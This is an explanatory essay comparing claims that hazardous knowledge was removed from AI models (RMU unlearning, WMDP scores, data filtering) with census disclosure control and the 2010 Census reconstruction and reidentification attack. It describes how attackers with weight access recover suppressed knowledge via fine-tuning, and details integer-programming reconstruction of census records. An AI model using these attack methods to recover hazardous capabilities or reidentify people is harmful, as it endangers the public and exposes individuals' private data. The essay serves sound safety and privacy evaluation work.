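# Stating the adversary in capability-removal claims: lessons from census disclosure control

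## What does it mean to say that a capability has been removed from an AI model?

Capability removal means making an AI model unable to do something, rather than training it to refuse. Researchers have tried it mainly on knowledge that could help a person build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. They change the model or its training data, test the model, and report that the dangerous knowledge is gone. The value of such a report depends on what the testers let an attacker do. Government statisticians have worked on a closely related problem for much longer. The US Census Bureau publishes detailed population tables, but federal law forbids it to reveal any one person's answers, so it too must decide what kind of attacker to guard against. Its protections for the 2010 census proved too weak, and the government was still changing the rules in 2026.

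A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training sets the weights. A computer runs the model on text, compares its prediction of each next word with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to improve the prediction, repeating this for hundreds of billions of words. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen body of text after the main training. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send in text and read the replies, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download.

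The sentence "hazardous biology knowledge was removed from this model" is close to what *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reported for Zephyr-7B, a small open model. After the removal procedure, the model's score on a test of hazardous biology fell from 63.7 percent to 31.2 percent, where blind guessing gets 25. The sentence is nearly true for a person who can only type questions and read answers, but false for a person who has downloaded the weights. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), which tested attacks on such models with full access to their internals, concluded that current methods "largely obfuscate hazardous knowledge instead of erasing it." *The WMDP Benchmark* did say that fine-tuning after the procedure was "not covered by our threat model," but the one-line claim omits that limit.

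### Refusal, suppressed output and removal

A model trained to refuse certain requests still has the knowledge to answer them, and attackers keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get past the training. Output suppression is a broader category. The developer may filter the model's output before it reaches the user, or alter the model so that it stops producing the forbidden content, but whatever produced that content stays in the weights. Removal would mean that the weights no longer hold the knowledge, so that no prompt and no examination of the model's internals, however thorough, could recover it.

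*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) warns that people treat suppression and removal as interchangeable, and that removal in the everyday sense isn't possible. Nobody can find a piece of information in a neural network and delete it the way a clerk deletes a row from a database. Engineers can instead take the unwanted documents out of the training data and train a new model from scratch, which researchers call the "gold standard" and which is often prohibitively expensive. Even a model retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still draw something very like him, because models generalize from the material that remains.

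Because of this expense, most work goes into unlearning, which means changing an already trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or the influence of chosen data. Li and colleagues used a procedure called RMU on Zephyr-7B, fine-tuning the model on two sets of text at once. The first set contains biology papers close to the hazardous material. On these papers, RMU pushes the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) toward a fixed random direction *u*, scaled up by a factor *c*, so that the later layers can't use them. The "forget loss" is the average squared distance between the activations and *c·u*. The second set is ordinary Wikipedia text, on which a "retain loss" penalizes any drift from the original model's activations. RMU updates only three layers to minimize the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, where α sets how much weight the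 developer gives to preserving everything else. Li and colleagues themselves suspected that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it."

Data filtering keeps the unwanted material out of training, so there is nothing to unlearn. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters this way. Its pipeline checks each document against a list of keywords and sends any document containing two or more of them to a second, smaller model, which judges whether the text is about the unwanted topic. Filtering used less than one percent as much computation as training. The strictest version skipped the second check and removed every document the keywords caught, about 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training set. The resulting models scored far lower on hazardous biology and no worse on unrelated subjects. However, they could still use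 a dangerous fact if someone pasted it into the prompt, so removing knowledge from a model does not necessarily remove the ability to use it.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a hybrid method that steers unwanted knowledge into a designated set of parameters during training, where a developer can access it later. Filters mislabel documents, and this method tolerates those errors better than filtering does.

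*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys the literature through mid-2026 and uses a three-level scale for the depth of unlearning. Behavioral suppression changes the model's output. Representation-level attenuation weakens the internal patterns behind the output. True forgetting leaves a model equivalent to one retrained without the data to be forgotten. None of the families of methods in the survey reaches true forgetting.

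### Scoring a capability

To say that a capability has gone down, someone has to measure it. The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* contains 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The tester takes the model's answer to be whichever letter (A, B, C or D) it rates most probable, so a model picking at random would get 25 percent.

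RMU also lowered two larger models' scores on the biology part, Yi-34B's from 75.3 to 30.7 percent and Mixtral-8x7B's from 74.8 to 34.0. Zephyr's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only one point, from 58.1 to 57.1, but performance dropped sharply on that test's virology and computer security questions, the ordinary subjects closest to the hazardous ones.

WMDP is a proxy that tests knowledge adjacent to the dangerous kind, because publishing questions about the dangerous knowledge itself would have spread it. The public release leaves out 122 biology questions judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the proxy tracks the more sensitive material reasonably well. But it tests only facts, and a model with a high score might be useless to an attacker who needs help putting them together.

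The 25 percent line is also questionable. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent on the biology questions. A test-taker who knows no virology but uses this strategy therefore beats the unlearned Zephyr by almost 15 points. A score near 25 may mean that a model can no longer process biology text properly, which is different from not knowing any biology. When Li and colleagues attacked an unlearned Yi-34B with automatically optimized prompts, it produced gibberish. To address such shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that other models could guess from the options alone, which left 868, and ran a second test in which the model never sees the options side by side.

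### The parts of an adversary model

An adversary model, also called a threat model, is a statement of an attacker's access, knowledge and budget, and of what counts as success. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For capability removal, it helps to list the budget separately and to define the goal as a threshold that can be checked.

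Access comes in three main grades. With query access, the adversary can only send inputs and read outputs. With fine-tuning access, the adversary can also train the model further through the developer's service, without holding the weights. With weight access, the adversary has the parameters and can inspect, alter or retrain them. Li and colleagues assumed that the adversary reaches the model through the developer's service and sees its output text and probabilities. They said that if the adversary fine-tunes the model through that service, the developer can run the unlearning again before putting the customized model online. That works if the developer does it every time. It can't work for a model whose weights are already on other people's computers, and they said that their method doesn't address relearning in that case.

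Knowledge is what the adversary has found out about the model and its defenses. NIST uses "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, "black-box" for one with little or none, and "gray-box" for anything in between. Knowing which unlearning method a developer used can help an attacker a good deal, since the attacker can then target that method's weak points.

The attack budget is the data, computation, time and skill the adversary has. O'Brien and colleagues gave their attackers 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text and about 17 hours on two high-end Nvidia chips. That is a serious test by the standards of the field, but a determined person could rent the same chips. A result under this budget may not hold under one ten times larger.

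The success threshold is the part people most often leave vague. Suppose an attack raises the unlearned Zephyr's score from 31.2 to 45 percent. The attack has recovered over 40 percent of the lost points, but the model still does worse than the longest-answer rule. Someone has to decide in advance whether that counts as success, and the sensible answer depends on the harm. Shankar and colleagues make a similar point about defenses. They consider behavioral suppression good enough against a user who tries to get a model to recite copyrighted text. For hazardous knowledge, where the attacker may have the weights, they require true forgetting, which no method they reviewed can achieve.

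Researchers may be tempted to choose a weak adversary because it makes their results look better. NIST notes that researchers have a history of publishing defenses against manipulated inputs that were tested against relatively weak adversaries and then broken by stronger attacks.

### The same problem in census tables

The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) describes the standing challenge of publishing useful statistics while protecting the people they are about. Statisticians call the methods for doing this "disclosure avoidance". In *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, Johnson and Bowen describe a three-way tradeoff among how much an agency publishes, how accurate the published information is and how well the agency protects confidentiality.

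The simplest method is suppression, which means withholding chosen values or whole tables. (A suppressed census table stays inside the agency, whereas a model with suppressed output still has the content in its weights, so a developer who publishes the weights releases the content too.) Coarsening means publishing less detail, for instance "30 to 34" in place of an exact age. In record swapping, the agency exchanges the locations of selected households before making any tables, usually choosing households that stand out from their neighbors. Beth Jarosz, writing for the Population Reference Bureau, describes a well-known case from 2010, in which the Census Bureau swapped the data of a white husband and wife on Liberty Island, New York, with those of an Asian household, so the published tables were wrong about who lived on the island.

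According to the Census Bureau's *Census Protections Evolve Continuously to Address Emerging Threats* (2020), the marshals who took the first census in 1790 posted people's answers in the town square so that neighbors could check them, and the practice lasted until 1850. A 1910 law first required the Bureau to ensure that nobody could identify a particular business from the statistics it published, and this protection was extended to people in 1940. The Bureau stopped publishing small-area data in 1930, withheld whole tables for the 1970 and 1980 censuses, and used swapping from 1990. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce moved back toward older methods, making coarsening the preferred method and suppression a last resort.

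The protections that failed in 2010 were swapping and aggregation (adding individuals up into counts), not suppression. According to *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2025), the Bureau swapped households in its file of 308,745,538 person records, then published tables from the swapped file, down to the census block, with no further protection. About 6.2 million blocks had residents, and some had exactly one. The Bureau was far stricter with samples of individual records, releasing at most a tenth of the file and identifying no area with fewer than 100,000 people.

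That difference in treatment contains an implicit adversary model, in which an attacker might match individual records against outside lists of names but could not reconstruct the records from tables alone. Abowd and colleagues reconstructed records from the tables. Anyone could download the tables, and the mistake in the rules was to underestimate what a person could do with them.

Census disclosure control resembles capability removal in AI models closely enough to be a useful comparison. The statistical agency and the developer both want to release something valuable while withholding some of its content, and withholding that content makes the release less useful. The agency's tables become less precise, and the developer's model becomes vaguer about virology. Both also face attackers who get better after the release. The Census Bureau blamed the failure of its older methods on the internet,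 faster computers and the mass of personal data online, and it could not have undone any of these by recalling tables already in circulation. Published weights are just as hard to recall, but a company can change or take down a model that runs on its own servers.

The comparison is weaker for the thing being hidden. A census record is definite, so the Bureau can check an attacker's reconstruction against the confidential file, but a capability has no clear boundary. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model may rebuild a lost ability, such as planning a chemical synthesis, by recombining harmless knowledge it was meant to keep. Much of the hazardous material is also public. Li and colleagues, for example, drew their biology texts from PubMed, a free index of medical research. An attacker who holds the weights can retrain the model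 on the same papers, while an attacker on the census has to infer the confidential answers from what the Bureau published.

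## How were individual census records rebuilt from published tables?

For half a century, statistical agencies assumed that tables of counts were safer to publish than the individual records behind them. A table counting the residents of a census block by age and sex, for example, doesn't contain anyone's record, so agencies gave it weaker protection. According to Abowd and colleagues, every major textbook on disclosure control recommends separate methods for tables and for individual records.

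In 2010 the Census Bureau's rules were much stricter for its public sample of individual records than for its tables. In the sample, it limited the number of records, left small areas unnamed, named no racial or other group with fewer than 10,000 members nationwide, altered some ages and capped extreme values. The tables had no minimum count for any area or group. The Bureau told users in the documentation that, because of swapping, they shouldn't assume that a count of one or two revealed anything about a specific person.

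*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) quotes a state demographer who said that in past censuses one could turn the tables into something like a file of individual records, but that doing so was "just a pain in the neck."

### Dinur and Nissim's theorem

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that too many sufficiently accurate answers about a database reveal nearly all of it. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, present the proof in a form close to real attacks. Suppose a database holds one secret about each of *n* people, recorded as 0 or 1, and the attacker already knows everything else about them. The attacker may ask only counting questions, such as how many women over 60 have a 1. Each answer may be wrong by up to *E*.

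If every answer is within *E* of the true count, an attacker can ask about every possible group of the *n* people, which takes 2ⁿ questions, and then write down any list of zeros and ones that fits all the answers to within *E*. That list must be right for all but at most 4*E* people. If it were wrong about more than 4*E*, it would give a 0 to more than 2*E* people whose true value is 1, or a 1 to more than 2*E* people whose true value is 0. The true count for that group and the count from the list would then differ by more than 2*E*. But the attacker asked about that group, and the answer was within *E* of both counts, so the counts can't differ by more than 2*E*, and no such list can exist. If every answer is off by up to 5 percent of *n*, the attacker still learns at least 80 percent of the secrets.

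Nobody can ask 2ⁿ questions about a large database. Dinur and Nissim also showed that asking about a much smaller number of randomly chosen groups, roughly proportional to *n*, is enough if the answers are more accurate. The attacker uses linear programming, a fast standard method for solving large sets of linear constraints, to find a list that fits the answers. With high probability, the list is wrong about at most a constant times *E*² people, so the attack works when *E* is well below √*n*. For a database of a million people, √*n* is 1,000. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023) argue in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification* that many publishers could tolerate errors of that size.

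They also argue, correctly, that the theorem doesn't mean every database can be rebuilt. Census tables don't count random groups, but Cohen and colleagues report that reconstruction also works with many other kinds of question, including counts of people who share a few attributes, as in census tables. For some simple kinds of question, though, a publisher can protect people by adding much smaller errors to the answers.

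Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer also caution that if an agency alters the records before it makes the tables, an attacker can recover only the altered records. The Bureau did this in 2010, when it made every table from its swapped file. But it added no noise to the tables, so they were exact counts of the swapped file, which is the best case for an attacker. Recovering that file then depended on whether the Bureau had published enough tables of the right kind.

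### Turning tables into equations

Census Bureau slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) compare more than 150 billion published statistics with about 1.5 billion confidential data points. The comparison exaggerates how much information was published, since many of the published numbers can be calculated from others (the men and women in a block add up to its population). The relevant number is how many statistics are linearly independent, so that none can be calculated by adding and subtracting the others.

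Abowd and colleagues used only 34 of the 180 sets of tables. Of those 34, 18 describe blocks and 16 describe census tracts, which are larger areas averaging about 4,000 people. For inhabited areas, the 34 sets contain 5.0 billion linearly independent statistics.

The team wanted to recover each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (in census terms, whether the person is Hispanic). The tables distinguish 2 sexes, 103 ages or age groups, 63 combinations of races and 2 ethnicities, which makes 25,956 possible kinds of person in each block. Let **x** be the list of how many people of each kind live there. Every published count is then a sum of some of the entries in **x**. The number of women aged 22 to 24, for example, is the sum of the entries for women of those ages, whatever their race and ethnicity. All the sums together can be written as

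**Ax** = **c**,

where **c** is the list of published counts and **A** is a grid of zeros and ones that marks which kinds of person each count includes. Every entry in **x** must be a whole number, zero or larger.

Ordinary algebra can't solve this system because the block tables supply fewer than 800 independent equations per block for nearly 26,000 unknowns. But each unknown is the number of people of one kind, so it must be a whole number and can't be negative. If a published count is zero, every unknown it includes must also be zero, and most counts in a small block are zero. Integer programming is a family of methods for finding whole-number solutions to such systems. The team ran Gurobi, a commercial integer-programming solver, on one tract at a time, without specifying a preference among solutions, and kept whichever one it returned.

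If a block has only one resident, rebuilding that person's record doesn't require a solver. The population table has a 1, the table of sex by age has a 1 under, say, men aged 45 to 49, and the race and ethnicity tables have a single 1 each. Together, these give the whole record except for the exact year of age, which the tables also give for anyone aged 21 or under.

The record might still describe someone else. The Bureau was more likely to swap households in blocks with few people, and it matched swapped households on the number of people and adults. If it swapped this household, the tables would correctly show one adult living in the block but could be wrong about everything else, as they were about the couple on Liberty Island.

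In a larger block, the attacker has to combine tables. Suppose a block has two women aged 25 to 29, one Black and one Asian, and the tables for that age group show that one of them is Hispanic but not which one. Another table gives the number of Hispanic residents of each race in the whole block. If it shows no Hispanic Asian residents, the Hispanic woman must be the Black one. If Hispanic residents of other ages make both the Black and Asian counts nonzero, the attacker needs further tables or can't tell which woman is Hispanic.

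In ACM Queue, Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale work through a fictional block of seven people. Its tables give some means and medians, and the agency has withheld every count based on one or two people. There are three men, with a median age of 30 and a mean of 44. The middle man is therefore 30, and the three ages add up to 132, so the other two must add up to 102. This cuts the possible combinations of ages from 317,750 to 30.

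The remaining statistics do the same for the other residents and for race and marital status. The whole problem, written as true-or-false conditions, has 6,755 variables, and a free solver finished it in about two seconds on a 2013 laptop. Only one set of seven people fits the statistics, so the tables reveal the records of everyone in the block, including the people the withheld counts were meant to protect.

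For the real census, two of the block tables together give the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age bands (single years up to 21, then bands of two to five years, then 85 and over). Anyone can therefore list the residents of every block with the correct sex and age band. Only race, ethnicity and the exact age within a band are left to solve for.

Abowd and colleagues could check their results against the confidential files. With ages in bands, 95.2 percent of the 308.7 million rebuilt records matched the swapped file on all five characteristics, and 91.9 percent matched the census responses as they stood before swapping. With exact ages, 48.5 percent matched the swapped file.

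In blocks with fewer than ten people, 99.9 percent of the reconstructed records matched the swapped file, but only 74.0 percent matched the unswapped responses. The attack had undone nearly all the protection from aggregation in these blocks. It didn't try to undo the swapping, so that protection remained. Swapping gave little protection nationally, however, because it had changed fewer than 4 percent of the records on these characteristics.

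### Knowing that a reconstruction is right

An outside attacker can't compare anything with the confidential files. When Gurobi returns a list of residents, some other list might fit the tables just as well, and the attacker needs to know how different it could be. Abowd and colleagues call their measure of this "solution variability". They take one reconstruction of a block and ask the solver for another that fits the tables and differs from it as much as possible. They then compute

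solution variability = 100 × (largest possible difference) / 2*N*,

where *N* is the number of residents. The difference is the sum, over all kinds of person, of the gap between the two counts. The formula divides by 2*N* because changing one record lowers one count by one and raises another by one. A score of 100 means that some other solution has no record in common with the attacker's. A score of 10 means that at most a tenth of the attacker's records could be wrong, perhaps in only one characteristic.

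A score of zero means exactly one set of records fits the tables. The Bureau made the tables from its own swapped file, so that file must fit them, and the attacker's list must be identical to it in every characteristic the attack covers. The calculation uses only published tables, so the attacker can prove this match without seeing any confidential data.

The team computed the score for all 6,207,027 inhabited blocks, with ages in bands. To make the computation manageable, they loosened the equations for tracts, requiring only that a block's count not exceed the count for its tract. Loosening the equations can only add solutions, so the published scores may overstate an attacker's uncertainty but can't understate it.

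The team reports a solution variability of zero for 70 percent of inhabited blocks, which have 97 million residents. The report's breakdown by block size, shown below, adds up to 69.4 percent of blocks and 88.6 million people, apparently because the 70 percent includes some large blocks whose variability is tiny but not zero.

| Residents in block | Inhabited blocks | Share with only one solution | People in those blocks |
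|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 1,823,665 | 99.5% | 8.0 million |
| 10–49 | 2,671,753 | 78.5% | 48.4 million |
| 50–99 | 994,513 | 32.6% | 21.5 million |
| 100–249 | 540,455 | 12.6% | 9.2 million |
| 250–499 | 126,344 | 2.9% | 1.2 million |
| 500–999 | 40,492 | 0.8% | 0.2 million |
| 1,000 or more | 9,805 | 1.1% | 0.2 million |

The large blocks are also vulnerable. At most 20.1 percent of records nationwide can differ from the Bureau's file in any reconstruction that fits the tables, again with ages in bands. In 2022 the Bureau approved releasing the reconstructed records, and the team's public archive contains the programs and inputs needed to rebuild all of them.

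### What each extra table adds

An earlier run of the attack left out two of the 34 sets of tables, one that counts all residents by detailed race and one that does so for adults. Without them, only 65 percent of blocks had a single solution. Adding them raised the share to 70 percent, and Abowd and colleagues put the gain at 14.3 million people. (That number depends on the rounded 97 million, so the true gain is probably smaller.)

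The attack already used tables of detailed race for non-Hispanic residents. Subtracting those counts from the counts for all residents gives the same detail for Hispanic residents, whose records were the hardest to determine. Neither table looks dangerous alone. Each extra table adds equations, which can rule out solutions but never add them, so solution variability can only fall or stay the same as an agency publishes more. An agency that reviews its tables one at a time may therefore approve a set that together allows the records to be reconstructed.

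Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer mainly blame the geographic detail of the 2010 tables, in which the Bureau published the exact total population and the exact number of voting-age residents for every block. They suggest that swapping without these exact block counts might have protected people as well as the noise-based method that replaced it. Jarmin and colleagues, who defend the change of method, also name the exact block counts as a cause, along with the extreme detail of the tables in general. Both sides accept that the 2010 tables were too exact for such small areas, but they disagree about whether the older methods could have fixed this.

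### Muralidhar's objection

The best-known objection to the reconstruction is that it isn't unique. Muralidhar's *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022) uses the example of a tract in Laramie County, Wyoming, with 8,164 residents. Thirteen were Black, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 29, spread over nine blocks. The tract tables give their exact ages: one was 25, seven were 26, two were 27, two were 28 and one was 29. The block tables give only the 25-to-29 range.

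An attacker who wants exact ages must therefore assign the thirteen known ages to thirteen men. The single 25 can go to any of the 13, the seven 26s can then go to the remaining twelve men in 792 ways, the 27s in 10 ways and the 28s in 3, which makes 308,880 assignments that all fit the tables. Some differ only in the order of men within a block, which Abowd and colleagues wouldn't count as a difference. For the tract's 263 white, non-Hispanic men in the same age group, there are more than 10⁴⁶ ways to place the 25-year-olds alone. Muralidhar called the number of possible reconstructions "practically infinite".

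Muralidhar then made ten reconstructions of the tract's 338 men aged 25 to 29 and matched each to an invented list of named people. On average, two reconstructions gave the same name to only 16 percent of the records, and no record got the same name all ten times. Muralidhar argued that the Bureau had treated one arbitrary solution as the truth, and that it needed to show that the solution was unique, or at least that most solutions would lead to the same conclusion about which record belonged to whom.

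The solution-variability results largely meet that demand. In Muralidhar's example, the 308,880 assignments differ only in exact year of age. Each puts the same number of Black, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 29 in the same nine blocks. A large number of solutions can therefore agree on everything except the men's exact ages.

Jarmin and colleagues add that Muralidhar misread the tables, treating ages under 20 as grouped at block level although one table gives them in single years, and using seven racial categories where the tables have 63. The block in the example had 450 residents, while the average inhabited block had 50. Jarmin and colleagues also found 935 tracts in which every block had a solution variability of zero.

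Muralidhar has a point about exact ages, however. In the Bureau's own comparison, fewer than half of the rebuilt records were correct in every field, including the exact year of age. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), a critical history of the Bureau's change of method, suggests that the Bureau turned to grouped ages because single years were so hard to recover. If the secret were a person's exact age, the 2010 tables would have protected many adults fairly well. But an attacker with a commercial list of names and birth dates already has the age and wants the race and ethnicity, and in most blocks the tables leave no doubt about those. How often the attacker could attach them to the right person depends on the list of names and on the swapping.

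An attacker also doesn't need a unique solution for the whole block. In the seven-person example from ACM Queue, leaving out two statistics raises the number of solutions from one to eight, but four of the seven people appear in all eight. One of them is an eight-year-old Black girl, so an attacker can be certain that she is in the file without knowing which solution is correct. *Generate-then-Verify* (2025) applied the same idea to real census tables, using integer programming to look for households that must be present in every solution. It recovered some households with certainty even when many versions of the block fit the published statistics.

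## Did the rebuilt census records reveal more than guessing would?

The rebuilt records had no names. A record might describe a Black, non-Hispanic woman aged 30 to 34 on a certain block, but an attacker would have to match it with a list of names to learn anything about a particular woman. Statisticians call this matching reidentification. Abowd and colleagues did this for the whole country, and critics replied that an attacker could have done about as well by guessing.

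### The Bureau's attacker

The attacker in the study works outside the Census Bureau and can't see its confidential files, but has all the published 2010 tables and can run the reconstruction. The attacker also has a list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, and can look up the census block for each address. The list doesn't give race or ethnicity, which the attacker wants to learn.

For each person on the list, the attacker looks for a rebuilt record with the same block, sex and age, or failing that, the same block, sex and age band. The attacker assumes that a matching record belongs to that person and copies its race and ethnicity onto the list. The attacker can match each rebuilt record to only one person.

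The result depends heavily on the list, so the team tried a poor one and a nearly perfect one. For the poor list, it combined files that the Bureau had bought from four data companies between 2009 and 2011, to approximate what any buyer could have had at the time. Of the 286.7 million usable entries, 106.3 million (37 percent) agreed with the census on a person's block, sex and age band. For the nearly perfect list, the team took the blocks, sexes and ages of 276 million people from the census responses, with a code standing for each person's name. No outsider had that list, but testing it shows what an attacker with excellent records could do. Most real attackers would have a list somewhere between these two in quality.

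When the attacker matches a listed person to a rebuilt record, the study calls it a putative reidentification. The team then checked the person's actual census response, as it stood before swapping. If the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity were all correct, the reidentification was confirmed. Precision is the share of attempts that were correct:

precision = 100 × confirmed / putative.

With the commercial list, the attacker made 166.1 million putative reidentifications, of which 68.5 million (41.2 percent) were correct. An attacker who skipped the reconstruction and assigned everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would have had a precision of 45.9 percent. The table below also includes an attacker who guesses at random in proportion to the block's makeup, and one who has the Bureau's confidential, unswapped records.

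| Where the attacker gets race and ethnicity | Precision, commercial list | Precision, list taken from the census |
|---|---|---|
| Records rebuilt from the tables | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| Commonest in the block | 45.9% | 76.6% |
| Random guess in proportion to the block | 39.9% | 66.3% |
| Confidential, unswapped records | 49.4% | 86.1% |

### The case that it was guesswork

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had never compared its results with chance. The Bureau's main result at the time was that 46.48 percent of rebuilt records matched a real person's block, sex, exact age, race and ethnicity. To estimate the matches expected by chance, Ruggles and Van Riper simulated 10,000 blocks of realistic sizes and filled them with people drawn at random from the national mix of ages and sexes. They then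 drew 10,000 more combinations of age and sex and checked each against a block. In 52.6 percent of cases, someone in the block matched. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block is correct for 77.8 percent of people. Multiplying the two rates gives a chance match rate of 40.9 percent, not far below the Bureau's result.

The simulation has a serious flaw, however. It counts a guess as correct if anyone in the block fits, even if it has already counted that person many times, whereas the Bureau's matching counts each real person at most once. Jarmin and colleagues added one line to the simulation's code so that it guessed "50-year-old woman" every time. The simulation then scored about 57 percent, although such women were less than 1 percent of the population.

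Ruggles and Van Riper had a stronger case about exact ages. In blocks with fewer than ten people, just over 20 percent of the Bureau's rebuilt records matched, about the rate expected from guessing at random within a five-year age group. But they also wrote that, if ages were left in groups, anyone could rearrange the main table into individual records with "near-perfect accuracy."

Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, used real census tables to show how well guessing could work. Francis looked up the most common race and ethnicity in each block and assumed every resident had it, which requires a person's address but not their age or sex. This gave an average precision of 75 percent for 98 percent of people. An early version of the Bureau's attack, using the nearly perfect list, reached the same precision for only 85 percent. Francis's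 guess was practically certain to be right for the 11 percent of people who lived in blocks where everyone had the same race and ethnicity.

Francis guessed people's race from 2010 tables that the Bureau had remade with the noise-based protection it planned for 2020. Francis argued that if such guesses violate privacy, the new protection doesn't prevent the violation, and if they don't, the Bureau's attack hadn't shown a violation either. Francis favored the second conclusion because the Bureau itself says its tables should allow this kind of inference.

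Kenny and colleagues had reached a similar result. According to Francis, they predicted individuals' race and ethnicity from surnames and census data, and found that an earlier, noisier version of the new protection didn't make the predictions worse. Jarmin and colleagues describe them as arguing that an agency should measure privacy loss by comparing what an attacker can infer about someone before and after the data are published.

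Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023) add that treating the quality of a reconstruction as a measure of reidentification exaggerates the risk. In Francis's example, anyone who knows roughly how many men and women are in a large group can write out a column of Ms and Fs that closely matches the real one, without learning anything about any particular person.

Abowd and colleagues accept that guessing does about as well on the national average. But that average is a poor test of confidentiality, because by its standard even publishing the whole census would hardly count as a breach. The last row of the table shows that if the Bureau had published its confidential records for everyone, including race and ethnicity, an attacker with the commercial list would have reached only 49.4 percent, 3.5 points better than guessing. Many of the errors come from the list, and having the true census responses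 doesn't correct a wrong address.

### What counts as a disclosure

The Bureau's reply to its critics depends on what the attacker could have learned if the person had never answered the census. In 2020, 96.7 percent of the 20,463 residents of Lincoln County, West Virginia, were White. Anyone who knows that a woman lives there can guess that she is White and will almost certainly be right. They could guess just as confidently if her form had gone missing, so the guess reveals nothing about her answers. Abowd and colleagues count an inference as a disclosure only to the extent that it depends on the person's own record. They call this leave-one-out reasoning.

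It gives a different answer from the before-and-after comparison, which counts any new inference about a person as a privacy loss, even if that person's data wasn't used. A study showing that smoking causes cancer changes what anyone can infer about every smoker, including those who weren't in the study. By the before-and-after comparison, all of them lose some privacy, and an agency could prevent that only by suppressing the finding. Kenny and colleagues tested their predictions on North Carolina's 2021 voter rolls. Jarmin and colleagues point out that some of those voters lived in other states in 2010, so North Carolina's 2010 tables couldn't have disclosed their census answers, however good the predictions were.

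Abowd and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with a block of ten non-Hispanic people, nine White and one Asian. To guess the race of a White resident, the attacker first has to leave that person's record out, and sees eight White people and one Asian person. Guessing the commonest race is right, and guessing in proportion is right eight times in nine. If the attacker leaves out the Asian resident instead, the other nine are all White, so both methods guess White and are wrong. Over the ten residents, guessing the commonest race is right nine times, or 90 percent. Guessing in proportion is right 9 × 8/9 = 8 times on average, or 80 percent. (The paper gives 81.1.)

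For the national comparison, the team used a shortcut that leaves everyone's record in, which slightly favors the guessers. The proportional guesser's expected score in a block is then the sum of the groups' squared shares, here 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent.

Suppose the Asian resident is the only woman in the block aged 30 to 34. The published tables show one woman of that age and show that she is Asian. Unless the Bureau swapped her household, an attacker who knows her name, address, sex and age learns her race from her own census response. Without that response, the tables would show no Asian woman in the block. Even an attack that gets all ten residents right beats guessing the most common race by only ten percentage points, because she is the only resident whose race that guess gets wrong.

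### People unlike their neighbors

A full leave-one-out test would require deleting one person's record, redoing the swapping, the tables and the reconstruction, and then repeating the process for everyone else in the country. That is impossible in practice, so the team looked at people in the same position as the Asian woman. Their race and ethnicity differed from the most common in their block, nobody else there had the same sex and age band, and only one set of records fit the block's tables.

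| | Commercial list | List taken from the census |
|---|---|---|
| People in this group | 908,000 | 3,364,000 |
| Matches the attack attempted | 587,000 | 2,418,000 |
| Precision of the attack | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Precision of guessing the commonest | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Precision of guessing in proportion | 20.9% | 20.2% |

For these people, guessing the most common race and ethnicity is nearly always wrong. The few correct guesses probably occur because the guesser used the swapped records, in which a different group was sometimes the most common. The attack infers race and ethnicity correctly for nearly all of these people, and is almost as accurate as an attacker who has the Bureau's swapped file.

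The attack also worked, though less well, on a much larger group of about 23.8 million people. They lived in blocks with fewer than 100 residents and did not share the most common race and ethnicity in their block. The attack's precision for this group was above 50 percent in every block-size class and at least 32.6 percentage points higher than that of proportional guessing.

These results answer most of Francis's argument. A method that always guesses the majority can't find anyone outside it, so its high average doesn't show that the attack was harmless. Francis also suspected that the Bureau's attack would work about as well on tables with the new protection. When Abowd and colleagues tested this, precision for the most exposed group fell to about 22 percent, close to that of guessing in proportion. The new protection therefore stopped nearly all the disclosure while allowing Francis's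 guesses about the majority.

### How sure an attacker could be

The 95 percent is the share of attempted matches that were correct, although the paper's abstract applies it to all 3.4 million people in the group. The attack correctly identified the race and ethnicity of 2.3 million of those people, or 68 percent. For most of the others, it found no record in the block with the right sex and age band, apparently because the Bureau had swapped their households. Swapping thus protected more than a quarter of the group but did little for the rest.

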